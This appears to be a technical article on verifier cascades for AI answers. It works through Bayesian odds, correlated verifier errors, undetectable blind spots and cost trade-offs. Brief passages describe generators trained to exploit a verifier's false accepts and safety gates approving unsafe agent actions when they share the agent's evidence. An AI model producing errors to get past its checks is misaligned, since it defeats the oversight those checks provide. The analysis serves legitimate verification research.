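# Verifier cascades with partly correlated checks: how reliability grows with more verifiers, and where it stops

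## Verifier cascades and what independent checks would achieve

A verifier cascade filters an AI system's answers through a series of automated checks, called gates. One model, the generator, produces a candidate answer. Each gate accepts or rejects it, and the cascade returns the answer only if every gate accepts. The program that does the checking is called a verifier. It may be a test suite for code, a proof checker or, very often, another call to a language model with instructions to look for mistakes.

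How much another verifier adds depends mostly on whether the verifiers make their mistakes independently. If they do, a handful of mediocre verifiers can turn a generator that is right about half the time into one that is almost never wrong. If they tend to make the same mistakes, later verifiers add less and less, and the errors that none of them catch limit how reliable the cascade can become. The independent case is much simpler and serves as the standard for measuring real cascades.

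### One gate, two kinds of mistake

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. One candidate is correct for every list. Another sorts the list and returns a single element from the middle, which works for lists of odd length but usually fails for lists of even length. The verifier writes a few test cases and runs them. It will usually accept the first candidate, but may reject it after miscalculating an expected value. It will accept the second candidate whenever none of its test lists has an even length.

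Two probabilities describe this behaviour. The true-accept rate, β, is the probability that a gate accepts a correct answer, and the false-accept rate, α, is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a true-positive rate, which is β, and a true-negative rate, which is 1 − α. Doctors call these the sensitivity and specificity of a test. Both α and β depend on the problem and the generator as well as the verifier. Zhou and colleagues used 15 language models both as generators and as verifiers, and found that β rises as problems get easier and that α rises as the generator gets stronger, because strong models make mistakes that are harder to spot. An error rate measured on one generator's answers may therefore be a poor guide to the error rate on another's.

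Suppose the generator is right 55% of the time and the gate has β = 0.8 and α = 0.2. Out of 100,000 candidates, 55,000 are correct and 45,000 are wrong. The gate accepts 44,000 of the correct ones and 9,000 of the wrong ones, so 83% of the accepted candidates are correct. The survivor reliability rₖ is the probability that a candidate is correct, given that all k gates accepted it. Here r₀ is 0.55 and r₁ is 0.83.

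The arithmetic is simpler in odds. The odds of correctness, P(correct)/P(wrong), are 55 to 45, or 1.22, before the gate and 44 to 9, or 4.89, after it. The gate multiplies the odds by β/α, which is 4 here. The log-odds ℓ, the natural logarithm of the odds, turn this multiplication into addition, so ℓ rises from 0.20 to 1.59, a gain of ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

### Unanimity, majority and independence

Unlike a majority vote, a cascade accepts a solution only if every verifier accepts it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) calls this rule "pessimistic voting". Its verifier judges each solution 16 times, and one rejection rules the solution out.

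If three gates have the error rates above and err independently, unanimity lets through 0.8% of wrong answers (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) and 51% of correct ones, so the odds of correctness rise 64-fold. Majority rule lets through 10.4% of wrong answers and 89.6% of correct ones, so the odds rise by a factor of about 8.6. Unanimity makes accepted answers more reliable, but it rejects 49% of correct answers, while majority rule rejects 10.4%.

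Real verifiers show the same trade-off. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), three inexpensive language models graded a benchmark of 1,000 proofs. When all three had to pass a proof, precision (the share of passed proofs that were good) was 0.855. This was 0.111 higher than under majority vote, which roughly doubled the odds that a passed proof was good. Recall (the share of good proofs that passed) was 0.135 lower. On a separate set of proofs, unanimity again had higher precision than majority vote, 0.861 against 0.776, and lower recall.

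A system can also take a majority vote without a verifier, by asking the generator the same question many times and returning the most common answer. This method is easy to confuse with a vote among verifiers, and it is the usual alternative to a cascade in cost comparisons.

"Erring separately" also needs a stricter meaning, because the verdicts of two useful gates are never independent in the plain sense. In the example, a gate accepts 53% of all candidates. An answer that the first gate has accepted is more likely to be correct, so the second gate's chance of accepting it rises to about 70%. This link is expected, since both gates are responding to whether the answer is correct. Two gates are conditionally independent if, once we know whether an answer is correct, knowing one gate's verdict doesn't help predict the other's. In the example, this means that the second gate accepts 20% of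 wrong answers and 80% of correct ones, whether or not the first gate accepted them.

### The Odds Law

The rule that a gate multiplies the odds follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In odds form, for one accepting gate, it is

P(correct | accept) / P(wrong | accept) = [P(accept | correct) / P(accept | wrong)] × [P(correct) / P(wrong)]

The last factor is the odds before the gate, and the bracketed factor before it is β/α. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, writes this ratio as Λ and calls it the verifier's discrimination; statisticians call it a likelihood ratio. The overall probability of acceptance, which appears in the usual form of Bayes' rule, has cancelled out.

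With k gates the derivation needs one more step. A correct answer passes all of them with probability βᵏ and a wrong one with probability αᵏ. This is the step that uses conditional independence; without it there is no licence to multiply. The odds then grow by a factor of Λ at every gate, and in log-odds

ℓₖ = ℓ₀ + k ln Λ

Gates of different quality each add their own ln Λ to the log-odds, and their order doesn't change the total. The algebra is old, and the medical guide *Likelihood ratios* gives the same rule for a series of diagnostic tests, where the pre-test odds are multiplied by the likelihood ratio of each result in turn. Aksu's contribution was to make the rule central to a general account of how to build reliable systems from unreliable problem-solvers, and to work out what it implies for cost.

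The main implication is speed. The probability that a surviving answer is wrong is

1 − rₖ = 1 / (1 + o₀Λᵏ)

where o₀ stands for the initial odds. Once this probability is small, each further gate divides it by roughly Λ, so failure falls exponentially with the number of gates. To find how many gates a given target takes, let δ be the failure probability that the user will tolerate. The odds must reach (1 − δ)/δ, and taking logarithms gives

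k ≥ [ln((1 − δ)/δ) − ℓ₀] / ln Λ

rounded up to a whole number. At Λ = 4, cutting failure by a further factor of ten costs about 1.7 gates on average; at Λ = 2 it costs about 3.3. Balayla (2022), in *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, had earlier derived the same formula for repeated medical tests. For a disease that affects 2% of people, a test with a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 must come back positive nine times before the diagnosis is 99% certain. With a likelihood ratio of about 20, three positives are enough.

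The effect of adding independent gates depends on the ratio Λ. At Λ = 1, a gate accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so ln Λ is zero and adding more gates doesn't change the reliability. If Λ is even slightly above 1, enough independent gates will reach any target short of certainty. If Λ is below 1, an acceptance is evidence against the answer, but Aksu points out that the verifier is still usable because reversing its verdicts raises the ratio above 1. If a checker never accepts a wrong answer, α = 0 and a single acceptance is enough to establish that the answer is right.

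The threshold is easy to meet, but meeting it does not make a cascade practical. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models check their own answers to questions about medical images, and the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers on average. A gate with that false-accept rate has a Λ of at most 1.41, even if it accepts every correct answer. Raising reliability from 0.55 to 0.999 would take at least 20 such gates, all conditionally independent.

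Training the generator can also lower Λ. If training rewards a generator for getting past a particular verifier, it may learn to produce the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Then α rises towards β and Λ falls towards 1, whatever the ratio was on ordinary answers. Aksu's guarantee therefore extends to such generators only if the ratio stays above 1 on the worst answers they could find. Proof checkers and type systems can meet that condition, but Aksu doubts that learned judges often do.

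### Five gates, starting from 0.55

The median example uses Aksu's figures: an initial reliability of 0.55, β = 0.8 and α = 0.2, with a target failure probability of one in a thousand. The gate-count formula gives 4.84, which rounds up to five gates. For a batch of 100,000 candidates, the cascade runs as follows.

| Gates passed | Correct answers left | Wrong answers left | Log-odds | Survivor reliability |
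|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55,000 | 45,000 | 0.20 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 44,000 | 9,000 | 1.59 | 0.830 |
| 2 | 35,200 | 1,800 | 2.97 | 0.951 |
| 3 | 28,160 | 360 | 4.36 | 0.987 |
| 4 | 22,528 | 72 | 5.75 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 18,022 | 14 | 7.13 | 0.9992 |

The log-odds column rises in equal steps of 1.39, while the reliability column flattens as it approaches 1. Five gates discard nearly all the wrong answers, but they also discard two thirds of the correct ones, as the second column shows.

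A system that has to deliver an answer can make up for rejected correct answers by having the generator produce a new candidate and restarting the cascade whenever a gate rejects. The rejected correct answers then take time and money but do not make the final answer less reliable, provided that each new attempt has the same 0.55 chance of being right. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested a one-gate version of this loop on 144 pairings of generator and verifier. They computed the expected improvement from a single round of verdicts, then let the generator retry until the verifier accepted. The computed figure predicted the measured improvement, and predicted it better when the generator was allowed ten attempts than when it was allowed three.

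In the five-gate example, a candidate passes all five gates with probability 0.18, so the loop needs about 5.5 attempts on average. Each attempt uses one generator call and five verifier calls, for a total of about 33 calls. If the cascade stops checking a candidate at its first rejection, the total drops to about 19. Aksu estimates "a few dozen calls".

Reliability depends on β and α only through their ratio Λ, and a gate with β = 0.4 and α = 0.1 has the same Λ of 4. Five of these gates would reach the same reliability of 0.9992, but they would reject 99% of correct answers, and the loop would need about 177 attempts.

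Aksu compares the few dozen calls with about 1,400 for the rival method, a majority vote over repeated answers from the same generator. The gap is real, but the 1,400 figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a guaranteed but rather loose bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value. A normal approximation gives about 950 votes. Both calculations treat all wrong answers as identical. On questions with many possible answers, the wrong ones tend to scatter, so the correct answer needs fewer votes to win.

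More important, a generator that is right 55% of the time is close to the worst case for voting, which works only above 50% and slowly just above it. If the generator is right 80% of the time and the verifier stays the same, 21 votes reach the target of 0.999, while the cascade needs four gates and about 15 calls. The cascade's advantage therefore shrinks from thirty or forty to one to almost nothing. The comparison also assumes that a verifier with Λ = 4 exists and needs no more compute per call than the generator.

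In a companion report, *Maestro Order*, Aksu (2026) simulated the whole loop with better verifiers (Λ = 6). Starting again from 0.55, two gates reached a reliability of 0.978 with an average of 7.4 calls, and four gates reached 0.999 with 17.3. Voting would need roughly 60 calls to reach 0.97 and 160 to reach 0.999, even with a generator that is right 62% of the time. The simulated reliabilities matched the formula to within 0.004, which was expected because the simulated gates drew their verdicts independently by design. The match checks the software and the algebra, but it is not evidence about how real verifiers err, because the simulation used no language model.

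### Why real checks may err together

There are reasons to doubt that verifiers err independently. A verifier that tests only lists of odd length will pass the faulty median function, and a second verifier with the same habit will pass it too, so the second acceptance adds nothing. Models from the same family share much of their training data and design, and may well share such habits. In a study of 37 models and nine benchmarks, Lu and colleagues found that verification helped more across families than within a family or when a model checked itself, and that the benefit shrank as the generator's and verifier's solutions became more similar. In the medical-image experiments of Jin and colleagues, all six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher, after adjusting for each model's general leniency.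 Hiding the answer helped little, because when the models solved the question afresh, they made the same error, or one compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases.

A prompt can also create the link. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five language models write tests for faulty programs. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when the models wrote them after the faulty code, and 25% when the models wrote them before any code. A misleading specification could do similar damage if all the verifiers misread it in the same way, even if they never see each other's work.

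Most of this evidence compares a verifier with a generator rather than one gate with another, which is a slightly different problem. If common training raised α by the same amount for every wrong answer, Λ would be smaller but the Odds Law would still hold. The law fails when some wrong answers are much easier to accept than others, because those that pass the first gate are then more likely than wrong answers in general to pass the second. Balayla gives a similar warning about medicine, where repeating a test soon afterwards under the same conditions may not provide a new observation, and a different test is better if one is available.

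Aksu's *Odds Law* works out how shared errors affect majority voting and sets a general limit on what verifiers can learn from the same evidence, but it acknowledges that "a tight theory of partially correlated verifier cascades remains open". A month later, Han (2026) took up the problem in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* by letting α vary from one wrong answer to the next.

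## Theory: how reliability grows when checks share errors

In Han's model, a distribution G describes how α varies across a given generator's wrong answers. Given an answer's α, the gates accept or reject it independently. Han starts with the simplest case, β = 1, in which no gate rejects a correct answer, and lets β vary later.

For example, a faulty median function that returns the largest number in the list fails almost any test, so its α might be 0.05. The earlier function that fails on lists of even length is harder to catch, and its α might be 0.55. If a batch of 1,000 wrong answers contains 500 of each kind, the first gate accepts 25 easy errors and 275 hard ones, 300 in all, so its measured false-accept rate is 0.3. The Odds Law then predicts that 90 wrong answers will pass the second gate, but about 152 do.

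Both gates accept 5% of easy errors and 55% of hard ones, so the second is no worse than the first. But the second gate receives a larger share of hard errors, because the first has already rejected most of the easy ones. The two verdicts are therefore not conditionally independent given an error.

### The log-odds after k gates

A wrong answer with a given α passes k gates with probability αᵏ. The share of all wrong answers that pass is the average of this over G. Call it mₖ, the mean of αᵏ (statisticians call it the k-th moment of G). Correct answers always pass, so by Bayes' rule k acceptances multiply the odds of correctness by 1/mₖ, and

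ℓₖ = ℓ₀ − ln mₖ

or, as a probability,

rₖ = r₀ / [r₀ + (1 − r₀) mₖ]

Within the model, both formulas are exact for any G. If every wrong answer has the same α, then mₖ = αᵏ and the first formula reduces to the Odds Law with Λ = 1/α. If α varies, mₖ is larger than the k-th power of the mean for k ≥ 2. In the batch above, the mean of α² is 0.1525 and the square of the mean is 0.09, which is where the 152 and the 90 come from.

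### Why each gate adds less than the one before

In the batch, the second gate added less evidence than the first. Han proves that this happens for every G in which α varies, using only the definition of variance.

Take the wrong answers that have survived j gates, and let q be their mean α. The next gate will accept a share q of them, so it adds −ln q to the log-odds. The answers it accepts are disproportionately those with a high α. Their new mean is E[α²]/E[α], where both averages run over the survivors before the gate. Since E[α²] equals E[α]² plus the variance of α, the new mean is

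q + Var(α)/q

Because a variance is never negative, the mean α of the survivors never falls from one gate to the next, and it stays constant only if all of them have the same α. As q rises, −ln q falls, so the plot of log-odds against k is concave (it keeps flattening), whereas under the Odds Law it is a straight line.

The first gate adds −ln ᾱ, where ᾱ is the mean of α over all the generator's errors. This equals the Odds Law's ln Λ when β = 1. No later gate adds more than the first, so the upper bound for k gates is k ln Λ. The line matches the curve after one gate but is too high from the second gate on. Even a careful measurement of a single gate therefore cannot reveal the error, which comes entirely from extrapolating to more gates.

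The same effect is familiar outside AI. The number of gates a wrong answer passes before its first rejection follows a geometric distribution, so a batch with varying α follows a mixture of geometric distributions. *On Divisibility Properties of Zipf Law and Relatives* (2026) notes that such mixtures always have a decreasing hazard rate, meaning that the longer something has lasted, the less likely it is to end at the next step. This happens because the items most likely to end tend to drop out early, so those that remain are increasingly the durable ones.

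How far the gains shrink depends on the largest α in G. In the two-kind batch, the first three gates add 1.20, 0.68 and 0.61 to the log-odds. Each later gate adds 0.60, because nearly all the surviving errors then have α = 0.55. The curve is then a straight line again, with half its original slope. The gains shrink towards zero only if G extends up to 1.

### Errors that follow a Beta distribution

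Han uses the Beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1, to get a whole curve from a few numbers. The density at α is proportional to αᵃ⁻¹(1 − α)ᵇ⁻¹, where a and b are positive parameters, and the mean is a/(a + b). When b is large, few errors have an α close to 1.

The Beta family suits a cascade because it survives selection. When a gate accepts wrong answers with probability α, it multiplies the density by α, which raises a by one and leaves b alone. The survivors of one gate thus follow Beta(a + 1, b), with mean (a + 1)/(a + b + 1), the survivors of two gates follow Beta(a + 2, b), and so on. Multiplying the acceptance rates of successive gates gives

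mₖ = a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

The two parameters are easier to interpret through the verdict correlation ρᵥ, the correlation between two gates' verdicts on the same wrong answer. Both gates accept with probability m₂ and each accepts with probability ᾱ, so the covariance of the verdicts is m₂ − ᾱ², which is the variance of α. A single accept-or-reject verdict has variance ᾱ(1 − ᾱ). Dividing one by the other gives

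ρᵥ = Var(α) / [ᾱ(1 − ᾱ)]

for any G. In the Beta case the numerator is ab/[(a + b)²(a + b + 1)] and the denominator is ab/(a + b)², which leaves ρᵥ = 1/(a + b + 1). *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the same expression for repeated attempts at a problem, with the chance of solving it in place of α.

ρᵥ also measures how much more likely a second gate is to accept a wrong answer once the first gate has accepted it. Of the wrong answers that the first gate accepts, the second accepts a share ᾱ + ρᵥ(1 − ᾱ). This share is ᾱ when ρᵥ = 0, as the Odds Law assumes, and rises to 1 when ρᵥ = 1, where the second gate accepts all of them.

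### From exponential to polynomial decay

Each factor in the product for mₖ can be written as 1 − b/(a + b + j), where j counts the gates already passed. When j is large, the logarithm of this factor is about −b/j. The sum of 1/j up to k grows like ln k, so ln mₖ falls like −b ln k, and mₖ itself falls like k⁻ᵇ. With the constants filled in, the probability that a surviving answer is wrong is approximately

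1 − rₖ ≈ κ k⁻ᵇ, where κ = [(1 − r₀)/r₀] × Γ(a + b)/Γ(a)

and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. Under independence each new gate divides failure by a fixed factor. Here one has to double the number of gates to divide it by 2ᵇ.

Han proves the power law for a wider class of distributions than the Beta family, and a rough argument shows why. A wrong answer has a fair chance of passing all k gates only if its α is within about 1/k of 1. If the density of G near 1 behaves like (1 − α)ᵇ⁻¹, the share of errors in that range is proportional to k⁻ᵇ, and the rest of G affects only the constant.

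Correlation alone does not produce a power law. The two-kind batch has ρᵥ = 0.30, yet its failures keep falling exponentially, by a factor of 0.55 per gate, because it contains no errors with α above 0.55. Whether a real cascade follows the power law depends on how many nearly undetectable errors the generator makes, which the mean and the correlation do not determine.

There is evidence from a closely related problem that such tails occur. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each try fails all k tries with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so 1 − p corresponds to α. The chance of failing every try on any one problem should therefore fall exponentially with k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that for the Pythia family of language models, a logarithmic measure of failure over 128 mathematics problems instead fell as a power law. The success rates had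 a long tail of problems that the models almost never solved, and a scaled version of the Beta model fitted them well. One model, Llama 3 8B IT, showed no such power law. These results are about generators, so they make Han's tail assumption plausible for verifiers but do not establish it.

### Ten gates, starting from 0.5

Han's worked example has an initial reliability of 0.5, a mean α of 0.3 and a verdict correlation of 0.3. Solving a/(a + b) = 0.3 and 1/(a + b + 1) = 0.3 gives a = 0.7 and b ≈ 1.63. The first gate accepts 30% of the wrong answers (0.7/2.33), the second accepts 51% of those that reach it (1.7/3.33), and the third accepts 62% of those that reach it (2.7/4.33).

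| Gates passed | Share of arriving wrong answers that the last gate accepted | Log-odds | Reliability with shared errors | Reliability if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.769 | 0.769 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 1.88 | 0.867 | 0.917 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 0.913 | 0.974 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 2.72 | 0.938 | 0.992 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 3.01 | 0.953 | 0.998 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 3.27 | 0.963 | 0.9993 |
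| 7 | 0.80 | 3.48 | 0.970 | 0.9998 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 3.68 | 0.975 | 0.99993 |
| 9 | 0.84 | 3.85 | 0.979 | 0.99998 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 4.00 | 0.982 | 0.999994 |

After five gates the cascade is 95.3% reliable, but it would be 99.8% reliable if the gates' errors were independent. Its failure rate is about twenty times higher than it would be with independent errors, and after ten gates it is about 3,000 times higher. The last five gates raise reliability by less than three percentage points. The tenth gate accepts 86% of the wrong answers that reach it, but it would accept only 30% of wrong answers that earlier gates had not filtered.

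Extending the table shows how slowly reliability grows under a power law. It takes 37 gates to reach the reliability that the independent model predicts for five, and 65 gates to reach 0.999, compared with six under independence. Beyond that, each tenfold cut in failure requires about four times as many gates, whereas under independence it would require two more gates.

Even a much weaker correlation matters. With the same mean α and ρᵥ = 0.1, five gates reach 98.9%, which leaves nearly five times as many failures as predicted. With ρᵥ = 0.5, five gates reach 90.4% and ten reach only 93.8%.

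These figures depend on the Beta shape. The two-kind batch has the same mean α and nearly the same correlation, but starting from 0.5, it reaches 97.5% after five gates and 99.87% after ten. For any G, the mean and ρᵥ exactly determine the reliability after one and two gates. From the third gate on, reliability also depends on the rest of the distribution, which by the tenth gate changes the failure rate by a factor of more than ten.

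### How many gates are worth paying for

Suppose that a correct answer is worth U and each gate costs c. Han chooses k to maximise U rₖ − ck, which means adding gates until the next one would raise reliability by less than c/U. With failure at κk⁻ᵇ, one more gate raises reliability by about κbk⁻⁽ᵇ⁺¹⁾. Setting U times this equal to c gives

k* ≈ (Uκb/c)^(1/(b + 1))

Under independence the corresponding count grows only as ln(U/c)/ln(1/ᾱ).

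In the worked case, if a correct answer is worth 1,000 times the price of a gate, the best number of gates is 6 with independent errors and 15 with shared errors. If it is worth 10,000 times the price, the best numbers are 8 and 37. (The approximate formula slightly overestimates the shared-error numbers, giving 16 and 39.) Someone who wrongly assumes independence will therefore buy too few gates here, and will stop at a reliability of 0.963 when 0.990 was worth paying for. Shared errors make each gate less valuable, but they also leave more failures for later gates to remove, and at moderate correlations the second effect is stronger. At ρᵥ = 1 the second effect disappears and one gate is best.

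The simplified objective includes the cost of all k gates even if an early one rejects the answer, and it leaves out the cost of generating a replacement. It also compares only cascades built from the same kind of gate. When ρᵥ is high, Han's advice is to stop adding gates and spend the money on a verifier that is likely to make different mistakes, such as one from another model family or a tool-based check.

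Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, tested how much this sort of planning matters with real verdicts. Like Han, Iyengar gives each answer its own probability of acceptance, but the verdict is a majority vote over calls to randomly chosen judges and doesn't require unanimity. A planner decided how to divide a budget between generating answers and judging them. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a planner that fitted the correlation between judge calls came within 0.11 percentage points of the best allocation in hindsight, while one that assumed independent calls fell 0.53 points short. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, the gaps were 0.06 and 0.23 points. Ignoring correlation made the results worse on both benchmarks, but only slightly. A planner only has to rank the options correctly, which it can do with quite inaccurate forecasts, but estimating how reliable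 the final answers are requires accurate ones.

### Testing the assumptions

Iyengar's data support the central assumption that α differs from one wrong answer to the next. They contain the verdicts of eight language-model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. On average, a judge accepted about 51% of these answers. If every wrong answer had that same α and the judges erred independently, about 15% of the answers would have been accepted by six or more judges, but a third were.

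Describing all the gates with one α per answer is harder to justify. Han appeals to a theorem that Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s. A sequence of verdicts is exchangeable if its probability does not depend on the order, so that accept-accept-reject is as likely as reject-accept-accept. De Finetti showed that any infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no outcomes behaves as if a hidden rate were drawn at random and every outcome were then produced independently at that rate. The hidden rate is α, and its distribution is G.

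The theorem can fail for finite sequences, and cascades are finite. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, give the standard counterexample, in which exactly one of two outcomes is a yes and each is equally likely to be the one. For verifiers, suppose that half of a generator's faulty median functions fail only on odd lengths and half only on even lengths. One verifier tests odd lengths thoroughly and the other tests even lengths. Each verifier accepts half of the wrong answers, and exactly one verifier accepts each wrong answer. No distribution G can reproduce this, because the mean of α² would have to be zero, which makes every α 0, and the mean of (1 − α)² would also have to be zero, which makes every α 1.

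In the counterexample, no wrong answers pass both gates, although the Odds Law predicts that a quarter will when each gate has α = 0.5. Verifiers that catch errors the others miss can therefore do better than the Odds Law predicts. Han's upper bound holds for gates that share a hidden rate, which can make their verdicts positively correlated or uncorrelated but never negatively correlated. *On a representation theorem for finitely exchangeable random vectors* (2014) shows that the mixture formula extends to any finite exchangeable sequence if some of its weights may be negative. But G is then no longer a probability distribution, and the proof of concavity fails because it needs a true variance.

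The theorem holds approximately when the gates are a small part of a long exchangeable sequence. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved bounds on the error, which Gavalakis and colleagues review. For k yes-or-no verdicts out of a possible n, the mixture formula is off by at most 2k/n for any probability. With ten gates out of a possible 1,000, that is 0.02. An error of that size would hardly matter for an event that happens half the time. But in the worked case only 0.018 of the wrong answers pass all ten gates, so the error could be as large as the quantity being estimated.

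Gates of different kinds are not exchangeable, because it matters which gate gave which verdict. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, had small language models check actions that AI agents proposed to take in software systems, such as changing access rights, in a benchmark that deliberately included out-of-date data. One verifier approved 75.0% of the unsafe proposals when its information came from the same upstream source as the agent's, and 37.3% when it read an independent copy, so the same model with a different source of evidence is in effect a different gate. When verifiers from two model families both had to approve, 62.9% of unsafe proposals passed if both verifiers relied on the shared source, and 22.9% if one of them read the independent copy. The advantage of a separate source did not reappear when the small verifiers were tested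 on questions about financial documents, so its size depends on the task.

Han concedes that such cascades need a separate α for every gate, and treats the single α as a first approximation in which a less correlated gate makes high values of α rarer. This approximation gets the direction of the effect right, but the single-α formulas alone are not enough to calculate how much a particular new verifier will add to reliability.

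Repeated calls to one language model fit the assumptions best. If each call samples a new output and cannot see earlier verdicts, the calls are independent given the answer, and α is the probability that a call accepts that answer. This case does not require de Finetti's theorem, and the sequence of calls can be arbitrarily long.

Repeating a verifier helps only if its verdicts can vary between runs. A fixed test suite normally gives the same result each time it runs on the same program, and so does a language model that always picks its most probable output. For such a verifier every α is 0 or 1, so αᵏ equals α, mₖ stays at m₁ and ρᵥ is 1. The first gate removes every error the verifier can detect, so further runs remove none. Iyengar proves that repeating such a verifier and taking a majority vote also leaves both error rates unchanged.

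## Theory: the limit set by errors that no check catches

Even verifiers whose verdicts vary from run to run may accept certain errors every time. Suppose a median function must leave its input list unchanged, but some of the generator's faulty versions sort the list in place and still return the right median. If every verifier compares only the returned value with the expected one, they will all accept these versions, however many lists they try.

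Such an error has α = 1. The blind-spot mass, w, is the share of the generator's errors that every gate always accepts. Han adds it to the model by giving a share w of the errors α = 1 and letting the rest follow a Beta distribution. The share of wrong answers that pass k gates is then

mₖ = w + (1 − w)nₖ

where nₖ is the share of the other errors that pass. As k grows, nₖ falls to zero, so mₖ falls to w and no further. Putting w in place of mₖ in the earlier formula for reliability gives the ceiling

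r∞ = r₀ / [r₀ + (1 − r₀)w]

The cascade can raise the log-odds by −ln mₖ, which never exceeds −ln w, however many gates it has. This limit does not depend on the Beta distribution, since nₖ falls to zero for any errors whose α is below 1.

If no check catches a tenth of the errors (w = 0.1), the odds of a correct answer can rise at most tenfold. A generator that is right 50% of the time can reach at most 90.9%, and one that is right 90% of the time can reach at most 98.9%. The evidence limit is ln 10 ≈ 2.3, less than the evidence from two independent gates with β = 0.8 and α = 0.2. In the ten-gate example with shared errors, reliability was 95.3% after five gates and 98.2% after ten. If a tenth of the errors had α = 1 and the rest kept the same Beta distribution, those figures would be 87.4% and 89.6%.

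Even a small share of undetectable errors, w, rules out high accuracy targets. To raise accuracy from 50% to 99.9%, w must be below about 0.1%. Starting from 90%, it must be below about 0.9%. However, w can rise as the generator improves, because it is a share of the generator's errors. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong and 50 of those errors are undetectable. If training corrects 400 of the detectable errors, 100 wrong answers remain, and half of them are undetectable. The ceiling on accuracy rises from 90.9% to 94.7%, but it would have risen to 98.9% if w had stayed at 10%. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect, which is a reason to expect something like this.

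The blind spot also depends on the gates. A verifier that compares the input list before and after the call would reject the functions that sort in place. Suppose a cascade has reached its ceiling at odds of 10 to 1, and a new kind of gate accepts every correct answer but only 20% of the blind-spot errors. That one gate raises the odds to 50 to 1, or 98.0%, while another gate of the old kind would add nothing. (All these figures assume that no gate rejects a correct answer. With false rejections, the ceiling also depends on the share of correct answers that always pass.)

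### A ceiling or slow growth

Reliability has a true ceiling only if some errors have α exactly equal to 1. The Beta distribution alone includes errors with α arbitrarily close to 1, but the cascade in the earlier example still reached 99.9% after 65 gates. In a short cascade, though, nearly undetectable errors look much like undetectable ones.

Han simulated two sets of errors to show this. In one set, the gates always accepted a tenth of the errors, and in the other they accepted that tenth 97% of the time. The table gives a simplified version in which the remaining 90% of errors all have α = 0.3 and the initial reliability is 0.5.

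| Gates passed | Reliability if a tenth of errors have α = 1 | Reliability if a tenth of errors have α = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| 5 | 0.907 | 0.919 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.931 |
| 20 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| 50 | 0.909 | 0.979 |
| 100 | 0.909 | 0.995 |
| 200 | 0.909 | 0.9998 |

The cascade with α = 0.97 and the one with a true blind spot are almost equally reliable after one gate. After five, they differ by little more than a percentage point, and both curves seem to have levelled off. With α = 0.97, the seventh gate raises reliability only from 92.3% to 92.5%, a gain too small to detect in a sample of a few hundred answers. From about the tenth gate on, each gate adds 0.03 to the log-odds, compared with 1.00 for the first, so every 23 gates halve the number of failures. This cascade's reliability exceeds 99.9% at the 152nd gate, while the cascade with the blind spot stays at 90.9%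 however many gates are added.

With only ten gates, the distinction hardly matters. An error with α = 0.97 has a 74% chance of passing all ten, and the remedy, as for a true blind spot, is a different kind of check. The distinction matters a great deal for predicting the reliability of a much longer cascade from a short one. It also makes w hard to estimate, since five verdicts per error were barely enough to distinguish Han's two sets.

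### Checks that read the same evidence

Aksu derives a limit from the evidence the verifiers can see, called Z. If every verdict depends only on Z, and perhaps on chance, no combination of verdicts can support a better decision than the best one based on Z itself. Aksu's proof uses the data-processing inequality, the information-theory theorem that processing data cannot add information about what the data describe.

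A more direct argument shows that survivor reliability has a limit. Each possible state of the evidence implies some probability that the answer is correct. Once we know the evidence, the verdicts add no information about correctness. The reliability of the accepted answers is therefore an average of these probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest one.

Suppose that several verifiers read the log of a single test run. Correct programs always pass the tests, and so do 20% of faulty ones. If half of all programs are correct, a passing log multiplies the odds by five and makes the program 83.3% likely to be correct. Now let each verifier accept every passing log but independently misread a failing log as a passing one 10% of the time. One verifier accepts 28% of the faulty programs, which gives a reliability of 78.1%. Two verifiers accept 20.8% and reach 82.8%. Adding more verifiers can't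 raise reliability above 83.3%, because they all accept the faulty programs with passing logs, which are a blind spot with w = 0.2. Rejecting some of the passing logs doesn't help either, because it rejects correct and faulty programs at the same rate and leaves the odds unchanged.

Aksu infers that gates that re-read the same signal are redundant and that their Λ falls towards 1. That is true in the long run, but the second verifier in the example still helped by catching most of the first one's misreadings. Repetition becomes useless only when the verifiers have extracted all the information in the evidence.

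Often the evidence fully determines the answer. A program and a precise specification together determine whether the program is correct, and a complete written proof is either valid or not. The best possible decision based on such evidence would be perfect, so Aksu's limit doesn't constrain a cascade that reads it. Real verifiers still fail on this material because they can't work out everything it implies. The limit is more useful where the evidence is incomplete, as with the out-of-date data in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark. A verifier won't find later changes to a record by reading an old copy, however carefully it reads.

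### The floor under majority voting

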